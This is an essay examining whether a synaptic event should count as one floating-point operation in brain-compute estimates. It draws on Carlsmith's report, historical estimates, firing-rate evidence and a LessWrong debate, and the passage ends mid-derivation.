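# Is one synaptic transmission worth one floating-point operation?

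## Synapses, floating-point operations and the habit of equating them

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that send electrical and chemical signals to one another. Most of these signals cross small junctions called synapses, and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion to a quadrillion of them. People who compare the brain with a computer usually measure both in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. They usually count one FLOP each time a signal reaches a synapse.

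Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when computers might match human abilities. The most common method he found assigns one unit of computation to each signal at each synapse, often with little argument. If each signal is instead worth 100 FLOPs, or a hundredth of one, the estimate for the whole brain rises or falls by a factor of 100.

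### How a signal crosses a synapse

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that take in signals, and one long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. At rest, the inside is around 60 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage briefly rises above zero. This spike, or action potential, lasts a millisecond or two and is, to a first approximation, all or nothing.

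The spike then runs down the axon. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation with a bare gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. The far end of the axon splits into branches that reach out to other cells, usually to their dendrites, with a very thin cleft in between. When the spike arrives, calcium flows into the axon's tip. The calcium can make small sacs fuse with the membrane and release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the cleft, but it often fails to. Transmitter molecules drift across, bind to receptors on the other side and open ion channels there. This shifts the voltage in that patch of the receiving neuron a little, upwards at an excitatory synapse and usually downwards at an inhibitory one. The receiving neuron fires only if enough of these shifts add up.

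From here on, a *synaptic event* means the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not the synapse releases any transmitter. A neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses causes 10,000 synaptic events every time it fires. The *synaptic weight* is a single number for the average effect of one event on the receiving neuron. Weights change with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of memory consists of those changes.

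### What a FLOP is

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation, a string of significant digits multiplied by a base raised to some power. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on two such numbers. FLOPs is the plural, and FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

Software for artificial neural networks spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products to running totals. Engineers call each multiplication and the addition that follows it a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and normally count the pair as two FLOPs. A signal arriving at a synapse also has an effect in proportion to a weight, and this similarity is a large part of why equating one synaptic transmission with one FLOP feels natural.

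Every FLOP also has a precision, the number of bits that the computer uses to store each value. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, 16 bits about 65,000, and 32 bits about four billion. Carlsmith treats 32 bits as the standard and 16 as half precision, and some chips use even fewer. Low-precision arithmetic takes less circuitry and energy, so "one FLOP" is a somewhat variable quantity.

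FLOPs measure only arithmetic. They leave out memory and data movement, which can be the harder problem. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain-scale network but lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Counting synaptic events

The standard estimate is a product of three numbers:

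brain FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOPs per event

Multiplying the first two gives synaptic events per second. Both are biological quantities, measurable in principle, though neither has proved easy to measure.

Synapses are a few hundred nanometres across, visible only under an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates give the average neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 of them, and the whole brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) collects measurements that give a more direct figure for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It lists an area of 190,000 square millimetres, a thickness of 2.5 millimetres and 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplying these gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex alone, which is within the range for the whole brain.

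Firing rates are more contentious. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, and older estimates of the brain's computing power often assume averages of 10 or 100. Lennie estimated the average from the cortex's energy supply. Human cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules a minute of ATP, which powers work in cells. About half of that ATP goes to the pumps that keep ions on the correct side of the membrane. The pumps use most of their share to hold neurons and their supporting cells at resting voltage, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. For each spike and the currents it sets off at all the synapses downstream, the pumps use 2.2 billion molecules. Across 19 billion cortical neurons, the ATP left for spikes can therefore support an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one every six seconds.

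Lennie then repeated the calculation with inputs that all lower the estimated energy use per spike, and got an average of 0.94 spikes per second per neuron. On his best estimate, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does at an average of 1.8, and more than the whole body does at 13.

The weakness of this calculation is that it finds the energy for spikes by subtracting one large number from another. Lennie reports that no single uncertainty has a large effect. This is fair for changes that raise the estimated rate, since the largest increase from a single change in his supplement, a higher figure for glucose consumption, brings it to 0.51. It is less fair for changes that lower the rate, which drops to 0.02 if the pumps take 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%. The estimate is therefore better for ruling out high average rates than for determining the actual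 average. It also covers only the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, for which *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone et al., 2013) gives a spontaneous rate of about 0.5 spikes a second.

People believed in the figure of 10 mostly because of how physiologists recorded. According to *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, the standard practice until 10 or 15 years ago was to push a single metal electrode through the tissue until it picked up a cell that was firing vigorously, which left quiet cells out of the sample. The analysis added to the bias, because the software that assigns recorded spikes to individual neurons needs tens of spikes to identify one. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* notes that experimenters also tend to look for the stimuli that excite their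 cells most. About a hundred neurons should lie within range of an electrode tip, yet *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* puts the number usually identified below ten. Some of the missing neurons may be silent, but the electrode may also damage some cells and screen off others.

Researchers can avoid most of this bias by pressing a glass pipette against a neuron, which works whether or not the neuron fires. Hromádka and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, did this in awake rats and found that a sound typically drove only about 5% of neurons to a high rate. Activity was even sparser in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports that 163 of 190 recordings there, made while rats explored an arena or a maze, came from silent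 neurons. These neurons still worked, since they spiked readily when the experimenters injected current. The dentate gyrus is unusually inactive, so that proportion shouldn't be applied to the whole brain. But Marblestone and colleagues note that in several cortical areas, a small minority of neurons fires most of the spikes. The average rate in such a population is hard to estimate because the sample must include these highly active neurons in their true proportion.

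Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, giving most weight to the energy argument. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

Other methods give similar estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, which counts the same events under a different name, gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. Lennie's own rate and synapse density give about 5 × 10¹³ for the neocortex. An energy budget in *Data-Driven Neuromorphic DRAM-based CNN and RNN Accelerators* (2020) assumes the brain uses 10 watts and about 10⁻¹³ joules per event, which gives 10¹⁴ events per second and an average rate of about 1 spike per second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that gives 10¹⁵, the top of the range. However, Meier's calculation assigns all 20 of the brain's watts to spikes and synapses and leaves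 nothing for upkeep. Lennie estimates that only about 13% of the cortex's energy goes to reversing the ion flows that spikes cause.

The top of the range is also doubtful because more than half the energy a spike requires is used at the synapses. A brain with more synapses per neuron can therefore sustain fewer spikes on the same energy supply, and a quadrillion synapses that each receive one spike a second would use a lot of energy. The formula also multiplies two averages, which gives the right total only if neurons that fire often have about as many outgoing synapses as those that fire rarely. None of this narrows the range by much, and its ends still differ by a factor of 100.

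### Where the habit came from

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle set out the method in a newsletter article, *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ "synapse operations" per second. He then checked this against the brain's energy supply. A spike uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules on each one-millimetre jump along a myelinated axon, so a brain with 10 watts to spare can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is time for at most 100 synapses in a row, and that the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time. This gives one synapse per millimetre. Lennie's figures imply about 175 synapses on each millimetre of axon inside the cortex, so the agreement between Merkle's two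 totals looks like a coincidence.

Merkle did not actually say that a synapse operation was a FLOP. He thought that neither megaflops nor the other computer ratings of the day quite suited the brain, and he described synapse operations as low-level, intuitively less powerful than an addition. A separate estimate of his, scaled up from the retina and counted in additions, came to only 10¹² to 10¹⁴ per second. Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who founded the field of brain-inspired chips, was no closer to the equation. Mead (1990), in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, had about ten pulses per second reaching each synapse and credited the brain with 10¹⁶ "complex operations" per second. In the same article he argued that the elementary operations of nervous tissue come straight from its physics and are very different from those of a digital computer. Addition is among them, but it costs nothing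 extra, because currents that flow into the same point sum by themselves. (His numbers do not quite multiply, since 10¹⁶ synapses at ten pulses each would make 10¹⁷, and Carlsmith suspects an error somewhere.)

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the figure. In his 1999 estimate, which Carlsmith quotes, 100 trillion connections each perform 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. He used the same total in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he predicted that a thousand dollars' worth of computing would one day reach it.

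| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Mead | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ (as printed) |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |

The first three totals fall within a factor of two of one another, mostly by accident. Kurzweil assumes a tenth as many synapses as Merkle, but has each one operate twenty times as fast. Carlsmith collected a dozen or so estimates of this type, with totals from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Most of the spread comes from synapse counts and firing rates, because hardly anyone varied the number of FLOPs per synaptic transmission. He concludes that if the basic approach is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports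 totals as high as 10²⁸ FLOP/s from authors who vary that number or use a different approach.

Some engineers still equate synaptic transmissions with floating-point operations. *More than MACs* (2025) uses an up-to-date firing rate of 0.7 per second but still counts each synaptic event as one operation, then compares the total with the operations of AI chips. *Biological plausibility and stochasticity in scalable VO2 active memristor neurons* (2018) equates one brain spike with one multiply-accumulate for "simplicity". A multiply-accumulate is two FLOPs and a spike sets off thousands of synaptic events, so even the units in this one-to-one rule differ between papers. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (2015) is more cautious and says that nobody knows how many synaptic operations do the work of one multiply-accumulate on a given task.

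One FLOP per synaptic event is too low an estimate if synapses and dendrites carry out computation that it misses, and too high if synapses are so noisy and coarse that a typical event does less computation than a full arithmetic operation.

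## What it would mean for the two to be equivalent

Whether one FLOP is too much or too little for a synaptic event depends on what the FLOP is for. People who equate the two rarely specify this, and the question can be read in at least four different ways.

Someone might want to know how many FLOPs a computer needs to simulate a transmission's effect on the receiving neuron. Or they might care only about tasks, and ask how many FLOPs it would take to do the brain's work by any method, divided by the number of transmissions the brain uses to do it. They might be asking how many bits of information a transmission carries. Or they might be asking about the synapses' capacity, meaning how much arithmetic of her choice an engineer could do with them if she could choose the inputs and set the weights.

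A hypothetical neuron shows how far apart the answers can be. It has 100 synapses, each from a different cell. All 100 cells fire one spike whenever a light flashes, so each flash causes 100 synaptic events. The neuron fires if at least 50 spikes arrive together.

The simplest simulation of this neuron adds 100 weights to a running total, which takes 100 FLOPs, or one per event. A simulation that followed the current at each synapse as it rose and fell would take many more. But a computer could do the neuron's job by comparing one reading from a light sensor with a threshold. That takes about as much computation as one subtraction, or 0.01 FLOPs per event.

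The amount of information depends on how unlikely a flash is. If a flash occurs in one second out of every eight, learning that one has occurred provides three bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight possibilities down to one. A single event arriving alone would carry all three bits, and the 100 events together carry no more than that because they all carry the same information.

A single neuron that can only fire or stay silent lacks the capacity to return the sum of two eight-digit numbers, whatever its weights. A circuit of such neurons can add two whole numbers using two neurons and seven synapses per binary digit, or 64 neurons and 224 synapses for a 32-bit addition. A floating-point addition needs more, because the circuit must first align the exponents.

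Some published estimates start with one of these questions and end with an answer to another. Carlsmith quotes two that start with information. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assigned five bits to each signal and counted each bit as an operation, which gives five operations per event. In 1996, Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, assigned one bit to each event and divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit numbers, which gives one FLOP for every 64 events. Bostrom's figure per event is 320 times Freitas's. Only a factor of five comes from a disagreement about the brain. The remaining factor of 64 comes from how they converted bits to operations, and there is no general rule for that conversion.

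### Enough bricks for a bridge

Carlsmith asks about the whole human brain. He wants to know how many FLOP/s are enough to do any cognitive task it can do, where doing a task just means producing the right outputs from the inputs.

Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, and only one such bridge exists for you to study. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you won't know the minimum, because you have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. If someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, you can't answer until they explain what they want to know.

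People do talk about the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain, however, so Carlsmith sorted what they might mean into four groups.

The simplest meaning is the smallest number of FLOP/s that would match the brain's performance by any method. This is reasonably clear, but the brain is only one example of a system that does these tasks, so it is poor evidence about the minimum. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If he is right, the amount of computation the brain uses would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

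Another meaning requires the program to work like a brain as well as perform like one. It is hard to decide how alike the two have to be. Requiring a copy of every molecule is presumably too strict. Requiring only that the program divide its work between two hemispheres, as the brain does, seems too lax, because it could then do everything inside each hemisphere by some efficient method that no brain uses. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a brain vary with the level of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. AI Impacts lists 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the three levels that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, those figures would come to between ten thousand and a hundred billion FLOPs per event.

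Asking only for the brain's own algorithm, without the biological detail, may not solve this problem. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single such algorithm, because engineers can't identify one even in a machine they built. The MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, can run the video game Donkey Kong. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders, and the adders belong to a larger unit that does arithmetic. A description at any of these levels can accurately explain how the chip runs the game, but copying the chip at each level would take a different number of FLOPs. Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith a stricter rule, under which every state of the program must correspond to a state of the brain, and the program must move between them as the brain does. Carlsmith thinks that something like this might work, but he worries that the answer would still depend on which operations count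 as basic, and that the rule wouldn't settle it.

"Equivalent" can also refer to programs that people could find, such as the first human-built systems to match the brain. This meaning is the most useful for forecasting technology, but which programs people find depends on engineers, training methods and data, so we can learn little about them by counting synapses.

Carlsmith's last group consists of other analogies with human-made computers. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so the question of how many operations the brain performs per second has no clear answer until someone justifies counting one rather than the other. He finds a version of the capacity question more promising. It considers the most demanding useful task that a perfect programmer could make an unfamiliar computer do, and defines the computer's capacity as the smallest number of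 FLOP/s that would be sufficient for that task.

This definition does well on Christiano's test that a measure of computing power should rate an ordinary chip correctly, because even a perfect programmer can't get more FLOP/s out of a chip than it performs. The definition also credits a machine for being good at things other than arithmetic, which matters for a brain. But it requires distinguishing between programming a brain and rebuilding it. If programming means only teaching, the answer depends on how well people learn. If it includes adjusting synapses directly, some rule has to stop the programmer from turning the brain into a different device, and Carlsmith did not attempt to write that rule.

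Carlsmith found none of these meanings clearly better than the rest, so he instead estimated a number of FLOPs that would be enough to match the brain. The number doesn't have to be unique or as small as possible, and the program that uses it doesn't have to resemble a brain. This makes the estimate easier to defend, because showing that a number is enough is easier than showing that nothing smaller would do. But the estimate can't show that one synaptic transmission equals a particular number of FLOPs. If 100 FLOPs per transmission are enough, one might be enough as well, or a hundredth of one. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. People who quote this figure as the brain's computing power are treating an estimate of what would be enough as a measurement of what the brain does.

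### Counting the parts of a chip

Estimates based on synaptic events all use the same procedure: pick a part, count how often it acts, and charge a fixed number of FLOPs each time. Carlsmith tried this on a chip whose true rating he knew. The V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia sells for data centres, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who had no idea how it worked might charge one FLOP per transistor per tick:

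2 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

A transistor is a switch, and a FLOP takes many switches. Designs that Carlsmith cites need about 3,000 transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers and more than 20,000 for 32-bit numbers. The chip also needs transistors to store numbers, move them and control the process, and many of them do nothing useful in a given clock cycle.

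Simulation has the same problem. When enthusiasts simulated the 6502 transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at about a thousand ticks per second on a computer that ran at about a billion, so the host used around a million of its own ticks for each simulated one. That is a correct measure of what such a simulation requires, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the 6502 had the computing power of the host.

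The factor of 200,000 shouldn't be applied to the brain, because nobody knows whether synapses play the same role in the brain as transistors do in a chip. Carlsmith also points out that the method gives no indication of its own error. Someone who estimated 2 × 10¹⁹ for the V100 could correct it to 10¹⁴ only by learning how the chip processes information.

The estimate can also be too low, if the part is too large. The V100's arithmetic circuits sit in 80 big processor blocks. Counting one FLOP per block per tick gives about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is roughly a thousand times too low, because each block does many calculations at once. A synapse or a stretch of dendrite could likewise contain machinery that a single number leaves out.

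Carlsmith cites an analysis which found that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten independent dimensions. That suggests a good deal of repetition, as in the neuron that detects flashes, so simulating the whole network might take less computation. But molecular processes inside a synapse could carry out learning rules that take more than 100 FLOPs per event to copy. Counting synaptic events doesn't show which of these matters more.

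### Does a synapse multiply?

Carlsmith limits his claim to what a computer would need. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell makes the stronger argument that each event at the synapse is itself equivalent to one analog multiplication, or at most a handful of operations. (An analog device represents a number by a physical quantity, such as the size of a current, instead of by digits.) On this view, the brain performs about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second at low to medium precision. Cannell estimates that the more precise synapses have around 8 bits, partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, and partly because measurements in the hippocampus gave about 5. He puts most synapses well below 8 bits, some as low as one.

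Jake Cannell's larger thesis was that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency for a computer of its power and size. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found the case impressive but couldn't judge it, so in April 2023 he offered money to people who would check the technical claims. The comments under his post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, probably contain the most direct argument about whether a synaptic event is a FLOP.

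Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, began the debate by doubting that synaptic transmission could be anywhere near a physical limit on energy efficiency. A single transmission uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules and moves thousands of ions across membranes, and the cell then has to pump everything back. Cannell replied that the synapse uses this energy to do the equivalent of reading a weight from memory, multiplying and adding at low precision, and writing an updated weight back. He conceded that if a synapse performs only a one-bit logical operation, it is wasteful by many orders of magnitude. Whether the synapse counts as efficient therefore depends on which operation it is thought to perform, and Cannell based his view of that largely on an analogy with artificial neural networks.

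Max H, a regular LessWrong commenter, objected to the analogy itself, and restated his objection in July 2023 under the post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. He argued that a FLOP/s rating is a guarantee about a whole machine. If a computer performs a million FLOP/s, its user can every second supply any million pairs of numbers at the stated precision and get back a million correct sums or products. Nobody can give a brain's synapses arbitrary numbers and read off the results. Max H estimated that a person literally multiplying floating-point numbers manages less than 0.008 FLOP/s, or one multiplication every couple of minutes. The top of Cannell's range is about 10¹⁷ times higher.

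He also distinguished the computation needed to simulate a thing from the computation the thing performs. Even if tracking the particles of a gas in real time took a computer at least 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by any method, the particles wouldn't be performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By the same reasoning, a multiply-accumulate might be a good model of a synapse over some range of inputs without being an operation that anyone could use the synapse to perform.

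One of Cannell's answers was that the gas argument would also count against a graphics chip, because any physical process counts as computation only under some mapping between physical states and numbers. That is true, but the chip still differs from the synapse because its makers fixed the mapping in advance, and any user can test it with numbers of their choice.

Cannell's stronger argument was based on chips that engineers build for a single calculation. These are usually far more efficient than programmable chips, and nobody denies that they calculate. He argued that the brain has the same efficiency and can also rewire itself. Max H had already allowed for fixed wiring. His guarantee lets the chip's design fix which numbers are combined, but the chip must handle any values it receives. Cannell thought this requirement was irrelevant to a brain, which doesn't have to meet a manufacturer's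 specification and can learn to work with the quirks of each synapse. In his view, if detailed simulations show a synapse behaving like an analog multiplier with about 7 bits of precision, it is probably doing that calculation.

This seems a fair standard, and it makes part of the dispute a question for experiment. A fixed device can be rated in multiplications per second if someone states what it multiplies, over what range and with how much error. A chip's designer supplies those facts, but physiologists have to measure them for a synapse. Until they do, the claim that a synaptic event is equivalent to a multiply-accumulate is a hypothesis. It could be correct, but it would still not give the brain a FLOP/s rating in the engineer's sense.

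Max H and Cannell also disagreed about waste. Max H argued that even if every synaptic event were a perfect multiplication, the brain might not need most of them, just as engineers can often remove much of an artificial network without changing its behaviour. Cannell answered that the same is true of a graphics chip running a student's first experiment, which spends much of its time multiplying by numbers close to zero. People still quote the chip's full rating and treat poor use of it as a software problem. This is a good defence of counting events that achieve nothing, provided the rating measures a capacity that better software could put to other uses. Max H denied that synapses have such a capacity. He replied that Cannell still had to show that human thought requires those 10¹⁵ operations. Cannell answered that it obviously requires some of them, and treated how many as a question about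 software.

The prize did not settle the matter. Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to four other participants, mostly for work on the energy needed to erase a bit and the energy lost in wires, and he became much more sceptical of Cannell's physics. One winner, Steven Byrnes, disputed Cannell's view that the cortex and its partner structures learn by essentially the same operations as artificial networks, including multiply-accumulates. Byrnes declined to explain why because he thought the explanation could be dangerous to publish, so his disagreement gives others little reason to reject Cannell's view.

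Even on Cannell's terms, it is unclear what a synapse would multiply, because a multiplication needs two numbers and a spike is close to all or nothing. He replies that the timing of spikes can carry a graded value, which some synapses decode. Where timing carries no such value, the spike only multiplies the weight by one, leaving only the addition to count.

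## The simplest model: one addition for each spike that arrives

If a spike carries no graded value, a computer can simulate its arrival with one addition, or one FLOP, because there is nothing to multiply the synaptic weight by. The program adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives, and does nothing when none does. For example, if the neuron is at −60 millivolts and the weight is 0.2 millivolts, the new voltage is −59.8 millivolts.

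Carlsmith credits this argument to Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time. It ignores learning and treats a spike's immediate effect at the synapse as a voltage jump of fixed size. Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described the same model in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, but he treated one FLOP as a low-end estimate. His best guess was 10 to 100, partly because a synapse might adjust the size of the jump based on its recent activity and the chemicals around it. He thought thousands of FLOPs per event would be very strange, since a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms to compute with and each is somewhat random.

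Artificial neural networks do need the multiplication, because their units output graded numbers such as 0.37. Each input therefore takes a multiply-accumulate, or two FLOPs. A graded number corresponds more closely to a neuron's firing rate than to a single spike, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate. If it fires ten times in the interval over which a program measures the rate, one multiply-accumulate covers ten events at each synapse, or 0.2 FLOPs per event. Carlsmith therefore thinks that the analogy with these networks suggests fewer than two FLOPs per synaptic event. This holds for neurons that fire often, but at the low average rates he accepts, a rate model can easily need more FLOPs than the one-addition model.

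### One neuron, counted three ways

A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second undergoes 1,000 synaptic events per second. *Event counting* assigns FLOPs only when a spike arrives, so at one addition per spike, the estimate for this neuron is 1,000 FLOP/s.

A rate model uses firing rates instead of individual spikes. At each update it multiplies 1,000 firing rates by their weights and adds up the products, which takes 2,000 FLOPs. Updating once a second takes 2,000 FLOP/s, and updating ten times a second takes 20,000.

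*Time-step counting* includes an operation for every synapse at every time step of the simulation, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps and one addition per synapse per step, the total is 1,000 synapses × 1,000 steps per second, or 1,000,000 FLOP/s. Of every 1,000 additions, 999 add zero because no spike has arrived.

| Method | FLOP/s for the neuron | FLOPs per event |
|---|---|---|
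| Event counting | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rate model, 1 update per second | 2,000 | 2 |
| Rate model, 10 updates per second | 20,000 | 20 |
| Time-step counting, 1 ms ticks | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

For the rate model, the number of FLOPs per event is twice the number of updates per second divided by the firing rate. The rate model uses fewer FLOPs than the one-addition model only if each synapse receives more than two spikes between updates. At one spike per second, the program would have to update less than once every two seconds, which is far too slow for a brain that recognises an image in a tenth of a second. At 100 spikes per second, ten updates a second would take only 0.2 FLOPs per event.

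Neuroscientists disagree about whether firing rates are enough to explain what neurons do. A neuron shown the same stimulus twice rarely fires at exactly the same moments, and some neural prostheses work from spike counts in windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds. In a 2007 simulation, Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike among millions, and within half a second the whole network was firing in a different pattern. Noise in real brains constantly shifts spikes without disrupting thought, which is some evidence that brains don't depend on exact timing. But barn owls locate sounds using very precisely timed spikes. Carlsmith reviews this evidence and guesses that rates are sufficient in many contexts but not all.

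Another difficulty is that, at low firing rates, a neuron's "rate" over a short window is close to all or nothing. A neuron that fires once a second is silent in about nine out of ten 100-millisecond windows and usually fires once in the tenth. To get a graded number that quickly, a program has to pool many neurons. Suppose that 100 such neurons carry the same signal and each connects to the same 100 others. Together, these 10,000 synapses receive 10,000 spikes per second. A model with one variable for each group replaces them all with a single multiply-accumulate, which takes 20 FLOP/s at ten updates per second, or 0.002 FLOPs per spike received. At realistic firing rates, the large savings in computation come from merging neurons, since replacing spikes with rates one neuron at a time saves nothing.

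It is unclear whether the brain allows this kind of merging. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that a large part of neuroscience treats groups of neurons as redundant copies of a few variables. But he wasn't sure that modelling rates instead of spike times would save much computation compared with his estimate of 10 to 100 FLOPs per event.

### When a silent synapse costs something

For the whole brain, time-step counting gives much larger totals than event counting. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 1,000 ticks per second and one FLOP per synapse per tick, time-step counting gives 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Event counting gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The gap is a factor of 1,000 if the average synapse receives one spike per second, and 10,000 if it receives one every ten seconds. Halving the tick length doubles the gap without any change in the brain.

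Several well-known estimates use time steps by default, including those of Sandberg and Bostrom and of Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a network of spiking neurons assumes 10¹⁵ components, 10 FLOPs for each and 1,000 ticks per second. (Those numbers multiply to 10¹⁹, but the printed total is 10¹⁸, a mismatch that Carlsmith points out.)

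He regards the computation spent on silent synapses mostly as an engineering problem. Ordinary AI hardware multiplies by zero because skipping the zeros is awkward, and the chipmaker Cerebras estimates that this wastes 50 to 98% of the multiplications. Simulators can avoid the waste. In 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described a simulator of the cortex that updated each neuron at every time step but processed a synapse only when a spike reached it.

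A program can skip a synapse while it is silent if it can later calculate the synapse's state from the state at the last spike and the time since. A constant weight meets this condition. So does a quantity that decays along a known curve, because the program can apply a second of decay in one step instead of a thousand small ones.

The test fails if the synapse's state depends on something unpredictable during the silence. For example, its strength might change from moment to moment with the receiving neuron's voltage. If the program can't summarise that history in a few shared numbers, it has to follow each synapse at every tick. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons, cause a similar problem because current can flow through them without any spike. In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues take the number of spike transmissions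 as the minimum workload for a good algorithm, but only for networks that communicate by spikes. With gap junctions, the minimum can be much larger.

Carlsmith assumes that the weight stays fixed between spikes, and he counts the computation for learning separately. He acknowledges that the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude if this is wrong. For the immediate effect of a spike, counting operations per spike seems better than counting them per time step, because adding zero when no spike arrives has no effect on the receiving neuron. Counting every time step would make sense only for processes that continue between spikes.

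### The shape of the current

In the one-addition model, each spike changes the voltage instantly. At a real synapse, the channels that the transmitter opens take some time to close, so the current rises and then dies away. If two spikes arrive a couple of milliseconds apart, their currents overlap almost completely, but if they arrive much further apart, the currents may barely overlap. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that a model without this time course gives the wrong output, because incoming spikes need to coincide and add up properly.

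In his 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar included the time course of the response to each spike. He assumed that the response lasts 20 milliseconds and behaves like a second-order filter, which means that a program needs two changing quantities to reproduce its shape. He counted at least 40 FLOPs for each response. Carlsmith and Marblestone were both unsure how he arrived at this number, but one operation per millisecond on each of the two quantities would add up to 40 over 20 milliseconds.

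An allowance for learning raises Sarpeshkar's figure from 40 to about 50 FLOPs per event. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and an average of 5 spikes per second, which gives 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith's high-end budget of 100 FLOPs per event for synaptic transmission is also based mainly on the 40, which is one engineer's assumption and not a measurement. The other 60 are a safety margin for anything the 40 might leave out, such as a complicated use of randomness at the synapse.

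Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs would be a fair price if a program had to follow the current at each synapse separately. Usually it doesn't. Suppose that the current gᵢ through synapse i jumps by the weight wᵢ when a spike arrives and then decays exponentially with time constant τ, the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Between spikes,

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ

The neuron responds only to the total current, g = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. Adding up the equations for all n synapses gives

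dg/dt = −(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/τ = −g/τ

The total decays in exactly the same way as each of its parts. When a spike arrives at synapse i, the total jumps by wᵢ, just as the separate current would. One equation can therefore replace all n:

dg/dt = −g/τ + Σ wᵢ δ(t − tᵢ)

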